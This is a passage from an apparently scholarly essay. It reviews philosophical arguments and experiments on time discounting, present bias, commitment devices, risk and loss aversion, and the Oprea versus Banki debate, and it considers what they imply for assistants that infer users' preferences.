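Poverty can make the figure much higher. In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's models, people need to spend a certain amount, *s*, to survive, and the growth term is multiplied by *c* / (*c* − *s*), where *c* is their total spending. If survival costs $100 a week, this factor is 11 for someone who spends $110 and about 1.1 for someone who spends $1,000. With *η* = 1 and no pure time preference, the poorer person would need a return of 22 percent a year to justify cutting back now so that their spending could grow by 2 percent a year, while the richer person would need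 2.2 percent. In a standard experiment, the poorer person would appear very impatient, though both care equally about their futures.

Tannira and Bettencourt conclude that present-oriented behaviour is often a rational response to circumstances. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much of people's impatience comes from their circumstances. The risk of dying explains very little by itself, since it predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than the rates researchers observe. But an assistant should still check a user's circumstances before worrying about their values. If a user wrongly believes that a pension fund is about to collapse, the assistant can correct the belief without taking a view on how much the user should care about old age.

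### The case that pure time preference is an error

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that a rational person has equal concern for every part of their life. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that people prefer a present pleasure to an equally large future one even when the future one is certain, and concluded that our "telescopic faculty is defective". In his view, we see future pleasures as smaller than they are. The mathematician Frank Ramsey left pure time preference out of his 1928 theory of how much a nation should save, because he thought it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. (Three years earlier he had told a Cambridge discussion society that the eventual cooling of the world didn't trouble him, since at compound discount its present value was almost nothing.)

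Ramsey was writing about a nation, whose later enjoyments go partly to people not yet born. His objection is therefore partly about fairness between people, and it might not apply to someone who neglects only their own old age. Pigou's argument, that discounting is a mistake of perception like the Müller-Lyer illusion, does apply to a single life, and some evidence supports it. In 2011, Hal Hershfield and colleagues reported that people who saw digitally aged images of themselves set aside more hypothetical money for retirement. The images may have helped them see their future more accurately, but may also have changed what they cared about.

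The dispute is over whether anyone who gives a future pleasure less weight must have misjudged its size. Someone might predict exactly how much they will enjoy a holiday at 70 and still care more about one this summer. Similarly, we don't usually think people misjudge how much a stranger's toothache hurts just because they care more about their own.

John Rawls offered an argument that doesn't depend on misperception. As *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* recounts, he agreed with Sidgwick that when a benefit comes is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. He allowed that people may favour a near benefit because it is more certain. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan develops this approach in *Time Biases* with two principles: a rational agent always prefers that her life from now on go as well as possible, and her preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences.

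In the example from the first section, spending brings 10 units of good now and saving brings 15 later. Someone who spends because they care less about later has a worse life from now on than they could have had, so they violate Sullivan's first principle. They might reply that "as well as possible" already assumes that every moment counts equally. But the saver's life contains more good whatever day we consider it from, so it seems the spender must admit that they don't most want the life that is best for them. The real disagreement is about whether a rational person can admit this. David Hume thought that preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good was not contrary to reason, and Sullivan thinks it is.

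The second principle depends on the claim that nearness in time is arbitrary, which may also rule out preferences that seem reasonable. Derek Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a long, agonising operation yesterday or is due to have a much shorter one later today. Nearly everyone would rather have had the long one, even though that means more pain overall. If position in time is arbitrary, this preference is as irrational as impatience. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Preston Greene and Sullivan accept that conclusion and argue that philosophers who condemn the bias towards the near should also give up this bias towards the future.

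The argument can also be run in reverse. Being glad that pain is over seems perfectly sensible, so position in time must sometimes matter. Philosophers who want to condemn only impatience need some difference between it and this relief. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* points out that critics have accused the two biases of different kinds of arbitrariness, and looks for a kind that they share. For a designer, the hospital case is a warning that a principle strict enough to count impatience as an error may also count some tendencies that hardly anyone wants corrected.

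### The case that it is permissible

Parfit gave the best-known defence of caring less about one's distant future in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that it is reasonable to care specially about our future selves largely because they are psychologically connected to us, for example through shared memories, intentions and traits of character. These connections usually weaken over time. He thought it cannot be irrational to care less when there are fewer of them, since they are one of our reasons for caring.

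Parfit's argument supports only some kinds of impatience, because it defends discounting for weaker connections between a person's present and future selves, not for time itself. If those connections faded by 1 percent a year, a 30-year-old could give the year they turn 70 about two-thirds of the weight they give the current year. But a person today is connected to who they will be tomorrow in almost every way, so the argument does not support taking 100 today over 110 tomorrow.

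Critics dispute the premise that our concern should follow these connections. Bernard Williams imagined someone who learns that he will be tortured tomorrow, but that he will lose all his memories first. Most people would still be terrified in his place. If that fear is reasonable, something besides memory and character must also justify concern for one's own future. Parfit could answer that fear is a poor guide because it evolved to keep bodies alive, but his critics could reply that impatience is a poor guide for the same reason.

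Even if Parfit is right, it doesn't follow that an assistant should help a 30-year-old spend their whole pension. He thought that people who badly neglect their later selves may be acting immorally, much as if they were harming somebody else. On this view, pure time preference is a genuine value rather than an error, but perhaps one that should not count.

Parfit's other argument starts from a worry that Sidgwick himself raised. Many people think it rational to care more about oneself than about strangers. Parfit asks why, in that case, it can't also be rational to care more about the present than about the future. Defenders of equal concern reply that people are compensated for sacrifices they make for their own future, but not for sacrifices they make for strangers. This difference is important, but the compensation comes later, so it will seem adequate today only to someone who already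 cares enough about the future.

Neither side has shown that the other is confused. The arguments against pure time preference give people good reason to reconsider it, and they might persuade many. But a designer who treats a steady, informed preference for earlier benefits as an error has to rely on a principle that informed people reject. That is a weaker basis for calling the preference an error than a misjudged risk or a false belief would be.

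### How much hyperbolic discounting is bad arithmetic?

Much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from asking people what a delayed payment is worth to them today. This is hard to answer even for someone who knows exactly how patient they are. In *Complexity and Time* (2024), Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested whether this difficulty alone could produce the hyperbolic pattern.

Researchers asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months. They asked the same people to value immediate payments described as, for example, $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4 percent each time. The second question has a right answer, $50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64. Impatience can't affect people's answers to it because nobody has to wait for the money.

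People nevertheless answered as if they were discounting hyperbolically. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. The yearly impatience implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of real delay and by 4.8 points, or 86 percent as much, for each extra 12 rounds of shrinking. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the shrinking payments gave a *β* of 0.85, which economists would normally take as strong evidence of present bias. People who gave low values in one task tended to give low values in the other, with a correlation of 0.34.

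Enke and colleagues then asked 645 other people how sure they were of their valuations of delayed payments, and repeated some of the questions. When people expressed no doubt and gave the same answer twice, their impatience declined with delay only 10 percent as much as it did in the other cases. Making the questions harder made this decline steeper. For example, some people had 25 seconds to choose between amounts written like "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", which is $40. Most of the delayed payments were hypothetical, but the decline was also linked to doubt and inconsistency among 500 people who could win real food-delivery vouchers.

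This is unusually good evidence that a shared tendency is partly an error, because the shrinking task has right answers that don't depend on how much anyone should care about next year. But it doesn't show that the steady part of discounting is an error. Enke and colleagues chose 4 percent because it matched the monthly discount rate in their participants' real choices about time, which compounds to about 39 percent a year. This rate was much the same whether or not people doubted their answers.

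Task difficulty doesn't explain present bias in the strict sense either. When the researchers moved both payments four to six months into the future, people became slightly more patient, by about 4 percentage points a year. The equivalent change in the shrinking task made them seem *less* patient, and the effect with real delays was unrelated to how unsure people were. So people seem to have some genuine attachment to immediate money, though much less than the hyperbolic curve suggests.

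Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain where such mistakes might come from. In their theory, two options are easy to compare when they are similar or when one is better in every respect. $60 in 61 days is obviously better than $40 in 60 days, but hard to compare with $100 in three years. Experimenters usually ask people to compare a delayed payment with a list of immediate sums. When the comparison is hard, people's answers drift towards the middle of the list, so they undervalue payments with short delays and overvalue payments with long ones.

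If so, swapping the roles of money and time should reverse the pattern. Shubatt and Yang tested this on 300 people. Some stated how much money today was as good as, say, $30 in 240 days. Others stated how long a delay would make $30 as good as $27 today. The first group showed the usual impatience over short delays and patience over long ones. The second group showed the opposite, which is hard to explain if the hyperbolic curve simply reflects what people want.

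In a smaller experiment with 152 people, participants choosing directly tended to prefer smaller payments within a few months to larger ones about two years away. When asked to price the same payments in money, they put higher prices on the later ones. When asked to state equivalent delays, they again ranked the earlier ones higher. A value learner could therefore infer opposite preferences from the same people, depending on how it phrased its questions. Direct choices were still somewhat hyperbolic, though less so than prices, and Shubatt and Yang don't claim that difficulty alone explains hyperbolic discounting.

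Comparing real choices with riskless or immediate copies is a controversial method. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki and colleagues argued in 2025 that a similar study of lotteries got its result because some participants misunderstood the task. Oprea, who ran that study, disagrees. Confusion could also have inflated the results for shrinking payments. But it less easily explains why swapping money and time reversed the pattern in Shubatt and Yang's experiment, which didn't use such copies.

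### Present bias over work

Money is a poor test of present bias, because people who receive it today needn't spend it today. Work is harder to shift to another time. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had 115 people choose how many short typing tasks to do on each of three days, at various rates of pay. All the money arrived on the third day, so the researchers could vary how soon the work would happen without changing when people got paid.

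People agreed to do about 14 percent more work when they chose in advance than when they chose on the day itself. The estimates of *β* were between 0.70 and 0.79 for work and between 0.95 and 1.09 for money. The money estimates were statistically indistinguishable from no bias, although individuals differed a good deal. People predicted most of the change in their own choices, but not all of it.

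The true figure for work may be larger. In experiments like this one, people make many choices and carry out only those picked at random, so any one choice probably won't take effect. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when they knew their choice would take effect.

But not everyone who changes a plan has present bias. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) compared people's plans for particular dates with their choices when those dates drew near. At least half stuck to their plans. Of those who didn't, about half had shown no special preference for immediate payments when they answered all the questions on one day.

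People also learn things between making a plan and carrying it out. Someone who agrees on Monday to work late on Friday, and then goes home on time, may have had a worse week than they expected. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that when people can learn something new in between, changed plans are very weak evidence of inconsistency. For a wide class of preferences, an observer can rule out consistency only if the later ranking of two options *always* reverses the earlier one, which researchers rarely see. Strack and Taubinsky show that observers can learn more by measuring how much money people would give up for each option, as Cerrone and colleagues did with rates of pay.

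### Which self has authority?

Suppose an assistant has established that its user has present bias. On day 0 the user plans to wait for the 110, but when day 30 comes, the user wants the 100. Economists who study present bias usually side with the plan, by setting *β* to 1 and leaving *δ* as it is. Bernheim objected that this assumes the plan is what the person really wants. These economists therefore need a reason to favour the plan.

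A common defence of the plan to wait is that it has more support. If we treat the person on each day as a separate voter, all thirty from day 0 to day 29 would rather wait for the 110, and only the one on day 30 would take the 100. But each of those thirty would also take 100 over 110 if the offer fell due on their own day, so they favour waiting only when a later self has to do it.

The other usual defence is that people think more clearly at a distance. That is often true of decisions about eating doughnuts or shopping online, but distance also makes it easy to forget what something feels like. In 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported on women who were asked about pain relief before, during and after childbirth. They preferred to avoid anaesthesia a month beforehand, wanted it during active labour, and preferred to avoid it again a month afterwards. The calmer judgements outnumber the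 heated one here too, but few people would want a midwife to withhold anaesthesia because of them.

Some philosophers think the conflict between plans and choices doesn't need resolving. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes three positions. Neutralists hold that all bias towards the near is irrational. The social scientist's view, as the paper calls it, is that such a bias is rational as long as it never makes people reverse their plans. Permissivists, such as Craig Callender, accept even the reversals. Someone might choose to wait eight days for an extra cookie, regret it when the first cookie is within reach, and be glad of it again afterwards. A permissivist sees nothing irrational in this, since the person never holds contradictory preferences at the same time.

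Permissivism is a reasonable view about whether to criticise someone, but it is much less help to an assistant, which still needs a reason to side with either the person's earlier plan or their later choice. That reason will probably vary with the case, depending on when the person is better informed. Someone who misremembers at the checkout how little they enjoyed their last impulse purchase is worse informed there than at home, while a woman in labour knows more about the pain than she did a month earlier.

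### Do people want to be held to their plans?

People who know they have present bias and disapprove of it should be willing to accept something like the lock on the 110 described earlier. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) recommends this as a test to tell bias from uncertainty, because people who are only unsure what they will need will want to stay flexible.

Some people do want to restrict their own future choices. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their money until a date or savings target they chose. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 percent of the clients opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group. At an Indian data-entry firm, Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan let workers choose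 a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target and never paid more than the ordinary contract. Workers chose it 36 percent of the time.

These results suggest that some people are not content with their own impatience. But most of the bank's clients turned the account down, and their refusals are as hard to interpret as a refusal of the lock. Some may have worried about needing the money in an emergency. In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) found that many people in their experiment changed their plans, but also that people wanted flexibility, which someone who feared temptation should have avoided.

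Accepting a commitment is ambiguous evidence too. Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too little, and others that penalised them for going too much. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. They can't have needed help with both problems, so many of them were probably confused or inclined to agree to things. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made people more aware of their own inconsistency, although people who understand their weakness should want more help with it.

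An assistant should therefore not treat a single request to lock up savings as proof that its user regards their impatience as an error. A request repeated on different days, including days when the money is tempting, would be better evidence, because the user would not be making it only when planning ahead. If the user asks for the lock every January and begs for its removal every February, the lock shows only that they can foresee changing their mind. Similarly, a woman who expects to ask for an anaesthetic during labour might sign an instruction a month earlier to refuse her one. If she then asked for it, the midwife would still have to decide which request to follow.

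## Are attitudes to risk and loss errors?

Some dislike of risk is sensible. Suppose someone owns $100,000 in total, including a $75,000 house with a 1 percent chance of burning down this year. The average loss is $750, but the owner may have good reason to pay an insurer more than that, because a dollar matters more to people when they have less money.

Expected utility theory makes this precise by giving each level of wealth *x* a utility *u*(*x*) and weighting it by its probability *p*:

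*EU* = *p*₁ × *u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂ × *u*(*x*₂) + …

Suppose the owner's utility is the square root of their wealth in thousands of dollars. Going uninsured has an expected utility of 0.99 × √100 + 0.01 × √25 = 9.95, which is as good as having $99,002.50 for certain. The owner is therefore better off buying insurance at any premium below $997.50. An assistant that cancelled a $900 policy because it cost more than the average loss would serve its user badly.

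The same owner should accept a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100. The flip is worth $5 on average, and at this level of wealth the risk reduces its value by only about 3 cents. Yet many people turn down bets like this.

### Rabin's calibration result

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses this flip at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. The proof assumes only that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as a person gets richer.

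Call the value of the person's last $100 one unit. They won't stake it on an even chance of another $110, so the next $110 is worth at most one unit. Now suppose they already have that extra $110. The $100 they would stake this time is the top part of it, so it is worth at most 100/110 of a unit. They refuse again, which means that the following $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit, the $110 after that at most (10/11)², and so on. However large the prize, it is worth at most

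1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units

Losses grow in the other direction. Losing a second $100 costs at least as much as losing the first. Someone who has already lost $200 would refuse to stake a third $100 on winning back $110, and those $110 are worth at least as much per dollar as the first $100 was. The third $100 must therefore be worth at least 1.1 units. By the same reasoning, each $100 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the one two places before it, so losing $1,000 costs at least

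2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) = 12.2 units

No prize can make up for that, since none is worth more than 11.

Hardly anyone would refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of winning a billion dollars. So people who refuse the small coin flip can't be doing so for the reason that justifies insuring a house. They may have some other preference, or they may be making a mistake.

A story the economist Paul Samuelson told in 1963 suggests that refusing small favourable risks can be a mistake. A colleague refused a coin flip that would win $200 or lose $100, but said he would take 100 such flips. A hundred flips gain $5,000 on average and lose money overall only about once in 2,300 times. People meet many small favourable risks in a lifetime, but usually one at a time. In 2010, Justin Sydnor reported on customers of an American insurer who paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible,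 the part of a claim that the homeowner pays, from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than 5 in 100 made a claim in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 a year on average. Over 30 years, they would pay about $3,000 for cover worth less than $750. A homeowner who would reject those terms as a package but accepts them each year is making an error by their own standards.

### What prospect theory adds

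Prospect theory accounts for the refusals without the billion-dollar absurdity, because in it people ignore their total wealth and give losses extra weight. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that weight at about 2.25. The flip is then worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −57.5, so people refuse it, but they would risk $1,000 for any prize above $2,250. (This leaves out some smaller features of the theory.)

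The theory also explains what Tversky and Kahneman called the *fourfold pattern*. People seek or avoid risk depending on whether the chance is small or large and whether they stand to gain or lose.

| | 10 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | Prefer the gamble to $2.50 | Prefer $22.50 to the gamble |
| Losing $25 | Prefer losing $2.50 to the gamble | Prefer the gamble to losing $22.50 |

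Probability weighting produces all four preferences. On Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains, people act as if a 10 percent chance were about 19 percent, and as if a 90 percent chance were about 71 percent. The choices behind prospect theory mostly held up in the 19-country replication, but the choices alone don't show why people make them. Someone who pays $4 for a 10 percent chance of $25 may have misjudged the odds, or may know the odds and enjoy having something to hope for.

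### Can it be rational to dwell on the worst outcome?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people can rationally give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. With two possible outcomes, the gamble's value is

*u*(worst) + *r*(*p*) × (*u*(best) − *u*(worst))

where *p* is the probability of the best outcome and *r* shows how much the person cares about that chance. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which amounts to valuing a gamble at what they would get on average if they played it twice and kept the worse result.

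Someone with this *r* who values every dollar equally would refuse a single flip to win $200 or lose $100, because it is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars to them. But they would value a hundred flips together at about $4,150. Samuelson's colleague might therefore have been rational, though he would still have had reason to regret refusing a hundred flips one by one.

Expected utility theorists let people decide for themselves how good each outcome of a gamble would be, but insist that they judge the gamble by the average of those values, weighted by probability. Buchak thinks that people may also decide for themselves how far to trade security for a chance of doing very well. Someone who took the same gamble many times would get roughly the average result, but someone who takes it once gets only one of the outcomes, and it is not obvious why they should aim for the average.

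The main objection is that such a person breaks the sure-thing principle, and so may not carry out their plans. Suppose a coin flip pays $100 on heads. On tails, the person chooses between $30 for certain and another flip for $100. Before the first flip, planning to gamble gives a 75 percent chance of $100, which is worth 0.5625 × $100 = $56.25. Planning to take the $30 is worth $30 + 0.25 × $70 = $47.50, so they plan to gamble. But if the coin lands tails, the second flip is worth only $25, so they take the $30. They would pay beforehand to stop themselves from changing their mind, as a person with present bias might.

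A defender can answer that the person's situation has changed, because a bad result was unlikely before the first flip and is an even chance after tails. That makes the reversal understandable, but it still leaves the person worse off by the standards they held at the start. As an earlier section described, many people keep breaking the principle after hearing the arguments for it, so Buchak's view at least fits what many of them endorse.

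Buchak's argument covers less than prospect theory describes. Buchak ranks outcomes from worst to best, regardless of whether someone calls them gains or losses, so her argument doesn't justify accepting an operation with a 90 percent survival rate while refusing one with a 10 percent death rate.

### Oprea's riskless lotteries

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with versions that had no risk, much as the shrinking payments in the last section took the delay out of questions about time. It used sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid the amount in one box opened at random. As a *mirror*, it paid the average amount per box, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at more or less than $22.50 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

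In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 sets in both versions, with lotteries in one half of the experiment and mirrors in the other, in random order. For ten of the sets, they chose between the boxes and a list of sure sums that rose a dollar at a time. In the other two, which tested loss aversion, half the boxes held a loss of $10 or $15 and the other half held a gain, and people said how large the gain had to be before they preferred the boxes to nothing. With losses of $10 and gains of $14, for example, the mirror pays $2 for certain, so anyone who turns it down gives up $2.

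With the lotteries, people showed the usual fourfold pattern and weighted losses 1.5 to nearly 2 times as heavily as gains. With the mirrors, the fourfold pattern was about 97 percent as strong, and loss aversion about 80 percent as strong. In every task, the median difference between a person's lottery and mirror answers was zero. People who deviated further in the pattern's direction with mirrors also tended to do so with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 percent showed the pattern with lotteries but not with mirrors.

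When Oprea made the arithmetic easier by using 4 boxes instead of 100, the results hardly changed, so people probably weren't just miscalculating. Asking for valuations by a different method changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. The pattern was stronger among people who decided quickly, answered repeated questions inconsistently or doubted their own choices. Oprea also ran the experiment with 113 university students, who had more training and stakes five times as high. Their fourfold pattern was weaker with both lotteries and mirrors. The effects with mirrors also fell relative to those with lotteries, to 82 percent as large for the fourfold pattern and 54 percent as large for loss aversion.

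Oprea concludes that these patterns are largely mistakes that people make when something is hard to value, and that they should play no part in judging what is good for people. A value learner that accepted this would put probability weighting and most loss aversion in the planner. Oprea claims only that people's valuations of lotteries are a poor guide to their real feelings about risk, not that they have no such feelings.

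### Did people know there was no risk?

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the results to participants' confusion. Before the main tasks, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about the matching mirror, trying again until they were right. Three-quarters made at least one error. Uri Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that among the quarter who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was its true worth, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

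Oprea's participants showed other signs of confusion. Twenty-one percent gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Even among those who made no errors on the questions, the rate was 12.4 percent, higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies.

Careless answers can also produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks sums at random from a list running up to $25 will name about $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10 percent chance of $25 and far too little for a 90 percent chance. Data Colada points out that a plain choice between $2.50 and a 10 percent chance of $25 avoids this problem, since random answers would split evenly. When Wu ran an experiment with plain choices, people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently. But only half of them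 took the 10 percent gamble, which only weakly supports the idea that people are drawn to long shots.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects to using medians. If five people value a mirror worth $2.50 at $2.50, $2.50, $2.50, $5 and $9, the median is correct but the mean is $4.30. Among people who made no errors on the questions, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the mirrors' true worth in the direction prospect theory predicts in all ten fourfold and loss-aversion tasks. About three-quarters of these people's misvaluations went in that direction.

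He also thinks his critics overestimate the confusion. The questions were meant to teach people the rules, and the error rate on the mirror questions more than halved from the first to the last. Only 10 percent of people consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about a lottery. His main evidence is the correlation between a person's mistakes with mirrors and their behaviour with lotteries, which was about as strong among people who had made no errors on the questions.

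Both sides can be right about the numbers. The medians show that a typical person who understood the task valued mirrors correctly, and the means show that the remaining mistakes mostly ran one way. The correlation is harder to interpret, because people who drift towards the middle of a list do so whether or not there is any risk. Oprea accepts that this drift may be part of the explanation, and counts it among the shortcuts he set out to study. If he is right, the pattern is still a mistake, but partly a mistake in filling in lists of prices. A value learner trained on such lists could wrongly infer that its users like long shots.

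Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show these patterns without risk, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky drew on general facts about perception, such as the way people notice changes in temperature or brightness more than absolute levels. They expected similar patterns in choices without risk, and wrote that some of the patterns led to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Finding the patterns in mirrors therefore supports the theory. Wakker adds that a preference about risk can resemble preferences about other things and still be a real preference about risk.

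He and Oprea, then, mostly agree about whether these attitudes are errors. His proposal, described earlier, to strip loss aversion from a patient's survey answers before choosing a treatment depends on that judgment. But the judgment assumes that expected utility is the standard of rational choice, at least for probability weighting, and Buchak rejects that standard. Mirrors can't settle this disagreement because a mirror has only one outcome, so a person who gives extra weight to the worst outcome has no reason to do so there.

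### Do the patterns survive when people understand?

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways of identifying *improvable* choices. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information as the chooser, full knowledge of the chooser's aims and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. This category is slightly broader than mistakes, because it includes sensible shortcuts that the planner wouldn't need.

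Across seven experiments, more than 4,000 people made over 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online made 20 choices each. Some choices were between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30, with the sure sum $1 above or below the gamble's average payoff. A person who cared only about the average payoff would take the sure sum half the time, so taking it more often shows *small-stakes risk aversion*.

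Other choices tested the *common-ratio effect*. Suppose someone prefers $25 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $30. Dividing both chances by five gives a 20 percent chance of $25 or a 16 percent chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this divides the difference in value between the options by five, so it can't change which is better. But people choose the riskier option more often when neither is certain.

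One test of improvability is whether people understand their options. Some participants filled in a table of the chances and payments before each choice, and they made errors in 11 percent of the tables for gambles. People took the sure sum 75 percent of the time when the tables were correct and 67 percent when they contained errors. The common-ratio effect was also larger with correct tables, at 15 percentage points against 8. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to cause either pattern. However, the test missed about a quarter of the wrong choices in riskless tasks, where one option was worth more than the other.

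Another test is to ask people how confident they are in each choice, from 0 to 100. When confidence was below 50, people took the safer option 43 percent of the time, and the common-ratio effect reversed. When confidence was higher, they took it 78 percent of the time. If low confidence were a sign of error, the people making mistakes would be those who lacked these tendencies.

The remaining test, which Oprea also used, is whether the same pattern appears in riskless tasks. Bernheim and colleagues paired each gamble with a task that turned the probability into a multiplier, so an 80 percent chance of $30 became a certain 0.8 × $30. They later ran a version much closer to Oprea's, with 1,200 people. In the riskless tasks below, "safe" means the option that matched the safer one in the gambles. A person who made no mistakes would choose the "safe" option half the time and show no common-ratio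 effect.

| Group | Safe choices, real risk | Common-ratio effect, real risk | "Safe" choices, no risk | Common-ratio effect, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, tables after all choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Main experiment, tables before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| Oprea's format, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |
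| Oprea's format, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 16 points | 49% | 0 points |

The top row looks like Oprea's result, but the resemblance weakens as people understand the riskless tasks better. In the main experiment's tables, people described 12 percent of those tasks as gambles. They chose the "safe" option in 71 percent of these, compared with 53 percent of the rest. Some of the remaining resemblance may have come from people distrusting their own arithmetic, since they tended to avoid options whose value they had to work out.

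The bottom row is the hardest for Oprea to explain. If errors on the comprehension questions were a sign of low effort, and low effort caused the patterns, people who made no errors should have shown less risk aversion towards real gambles, but they showed slightly more. With the reminder, people still chose the lower payment in 27 percent of the riskless tasks, but these mistakes were scattered and mostly didn't resemble a dislike of risk.

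This is good evidence that small-stakes risk aversion and the common-ratio effect don't come mainly from confusion or hasty arithmetic, but it doesn't show that they are values. Bernheim and colleagues use their tests only to find grounds for discounting a choice, and a choice that passes may still involve an error the tests can't detect. The experiments involved no losses, so they don't bear on Oprea's findings about loss aversion. They also used plain choices, whereas the fourfold pattern comes mostly from asking people to price gambles.

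### What self-reported uncertainty means

People who say they are unsure about a gamble often seem to be unsure of its outcome rather than of their decision. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. In half the cases involving real gambles, the top-rated reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. A reason that implied a flaw in the decision, such as not having thought carefully about what they wanted, was rated highest in only 22 percent of those cases, compared with 52 percent for riskless tasks.

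Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, whose earlier research relied on such reports, responded to a draft with *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026). They think that not knowing the outcome makes it harder for people to tell which option they prefer, and that this is what people were reporting. They repeated the survey with 206 people and got almost the same result. In 49 percent of cases, the top reason was that people couldn't know the outcome. When asked what they meant, people said in 74 percent of these cases that not knowing how much money they would get made them uncertain which option they preferred. In the rest, they said only that they didn't know how much they would get.

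Enke and Graeber also looked at data from an earlier study in which people faced the same choice between a gamble and a sure sum five times in a row. Across 948 such choices, people changed their answers more when the gamble's payments varied more, with a correlation of 0.53. This supports Enke and Graeber's view that risk makes choosing harder.

One of Bernheim and colleagues' findings points the other way. They estimate that, in choices that included a sure sum, 50 percent of decisions to gamble were made with less than full confidence mainly because people couldn't know the outcome, compared with only 26 percent of decisions to take the sure sum. The figures would probably be closer if merely being offered the gamble made choosing hard. Still, people who couldn't decide may have been more likely to gamble. Another weakness is that the follow-up question offered only two answers, and the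 popular one sounds more thoughtful.

The two teams disagree less about what to do with these reports. Enke and Graeber say that they never meant uncertainty to be a general test for mistakes, and that their earlier writing was sometimes imprecise about this. They suggest that unusual choices may reflect people's incomplete knowledge of their own preferences, rather than errors or unusual tastes.

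Suppose a person has only a rough sense of what a gamble is worth and knows that gambles of this sort are typically worth about $12.50. They might sensibly give their first impression a weight of 0.8 and the typical value a weight of 0.2. If they first value a 10 percent chance of $25 at $2.50, they will settle on $4.50. If they first value a 90 percent chance at $22.50, they will settle on $20.50. Doing the same with losses completes the fourfold pattern, which could therefore arise without any taste for risk or faulty reasoning.

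Such a person has done well with what they know, but an assistant that could work out the values exactly would do better by ignoring the adjustment. It would need to separate the person's uncertainty about arithmetic from their uncertainty about what they want. It can remove the uncertainty about arithmetic by calculating, but it can't calculate how much the person would mind losing.

### Which attitudes look like mistakes?

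Wanting protection from a ruinous loss is a value, or at least follows directly from one, since each dollar matters more to someone who has few left. An assistant should not try to correct it, just as it should not try to correct a wish to own a house. People are clearly mistaken when their choice depends on a false belief or on how the options are worded, such as when they misjudge the odds, mistake a certain payment for a gamble, or refuse an operation because the doctor quotes the death rate instead of the survival rate.

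Reluctance to take a single small gamble now looks more like a taste than it did in 2024, because it is at least as strong among people who understand what they are choosing. Some may dislike the disappointment of losing, and others may give extra weight to the worst outcome for the reasons Buchak gives. The common-ratio effect looks like a taste for the same reason, though the planning problem counts against this reading. But refusing hundreds of small favourable gambles over a lifetime looks like a mistake for anyone who would accept them as a package. An assistant can find out whether its user would accept the package by showing them the thirty-year total.

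It is unclear whether overweighting small chances is an error. Much of the evidence comes from lists of prices, which can produce the pattern by themselves, and people seem less fond of long shots when they choose directly between options. But people who made no errors on Oprea's comprehension questions still tended to overvalue long shots. And someone who buys a lottery ticket to enjoy a week of daydreaming has made no error.

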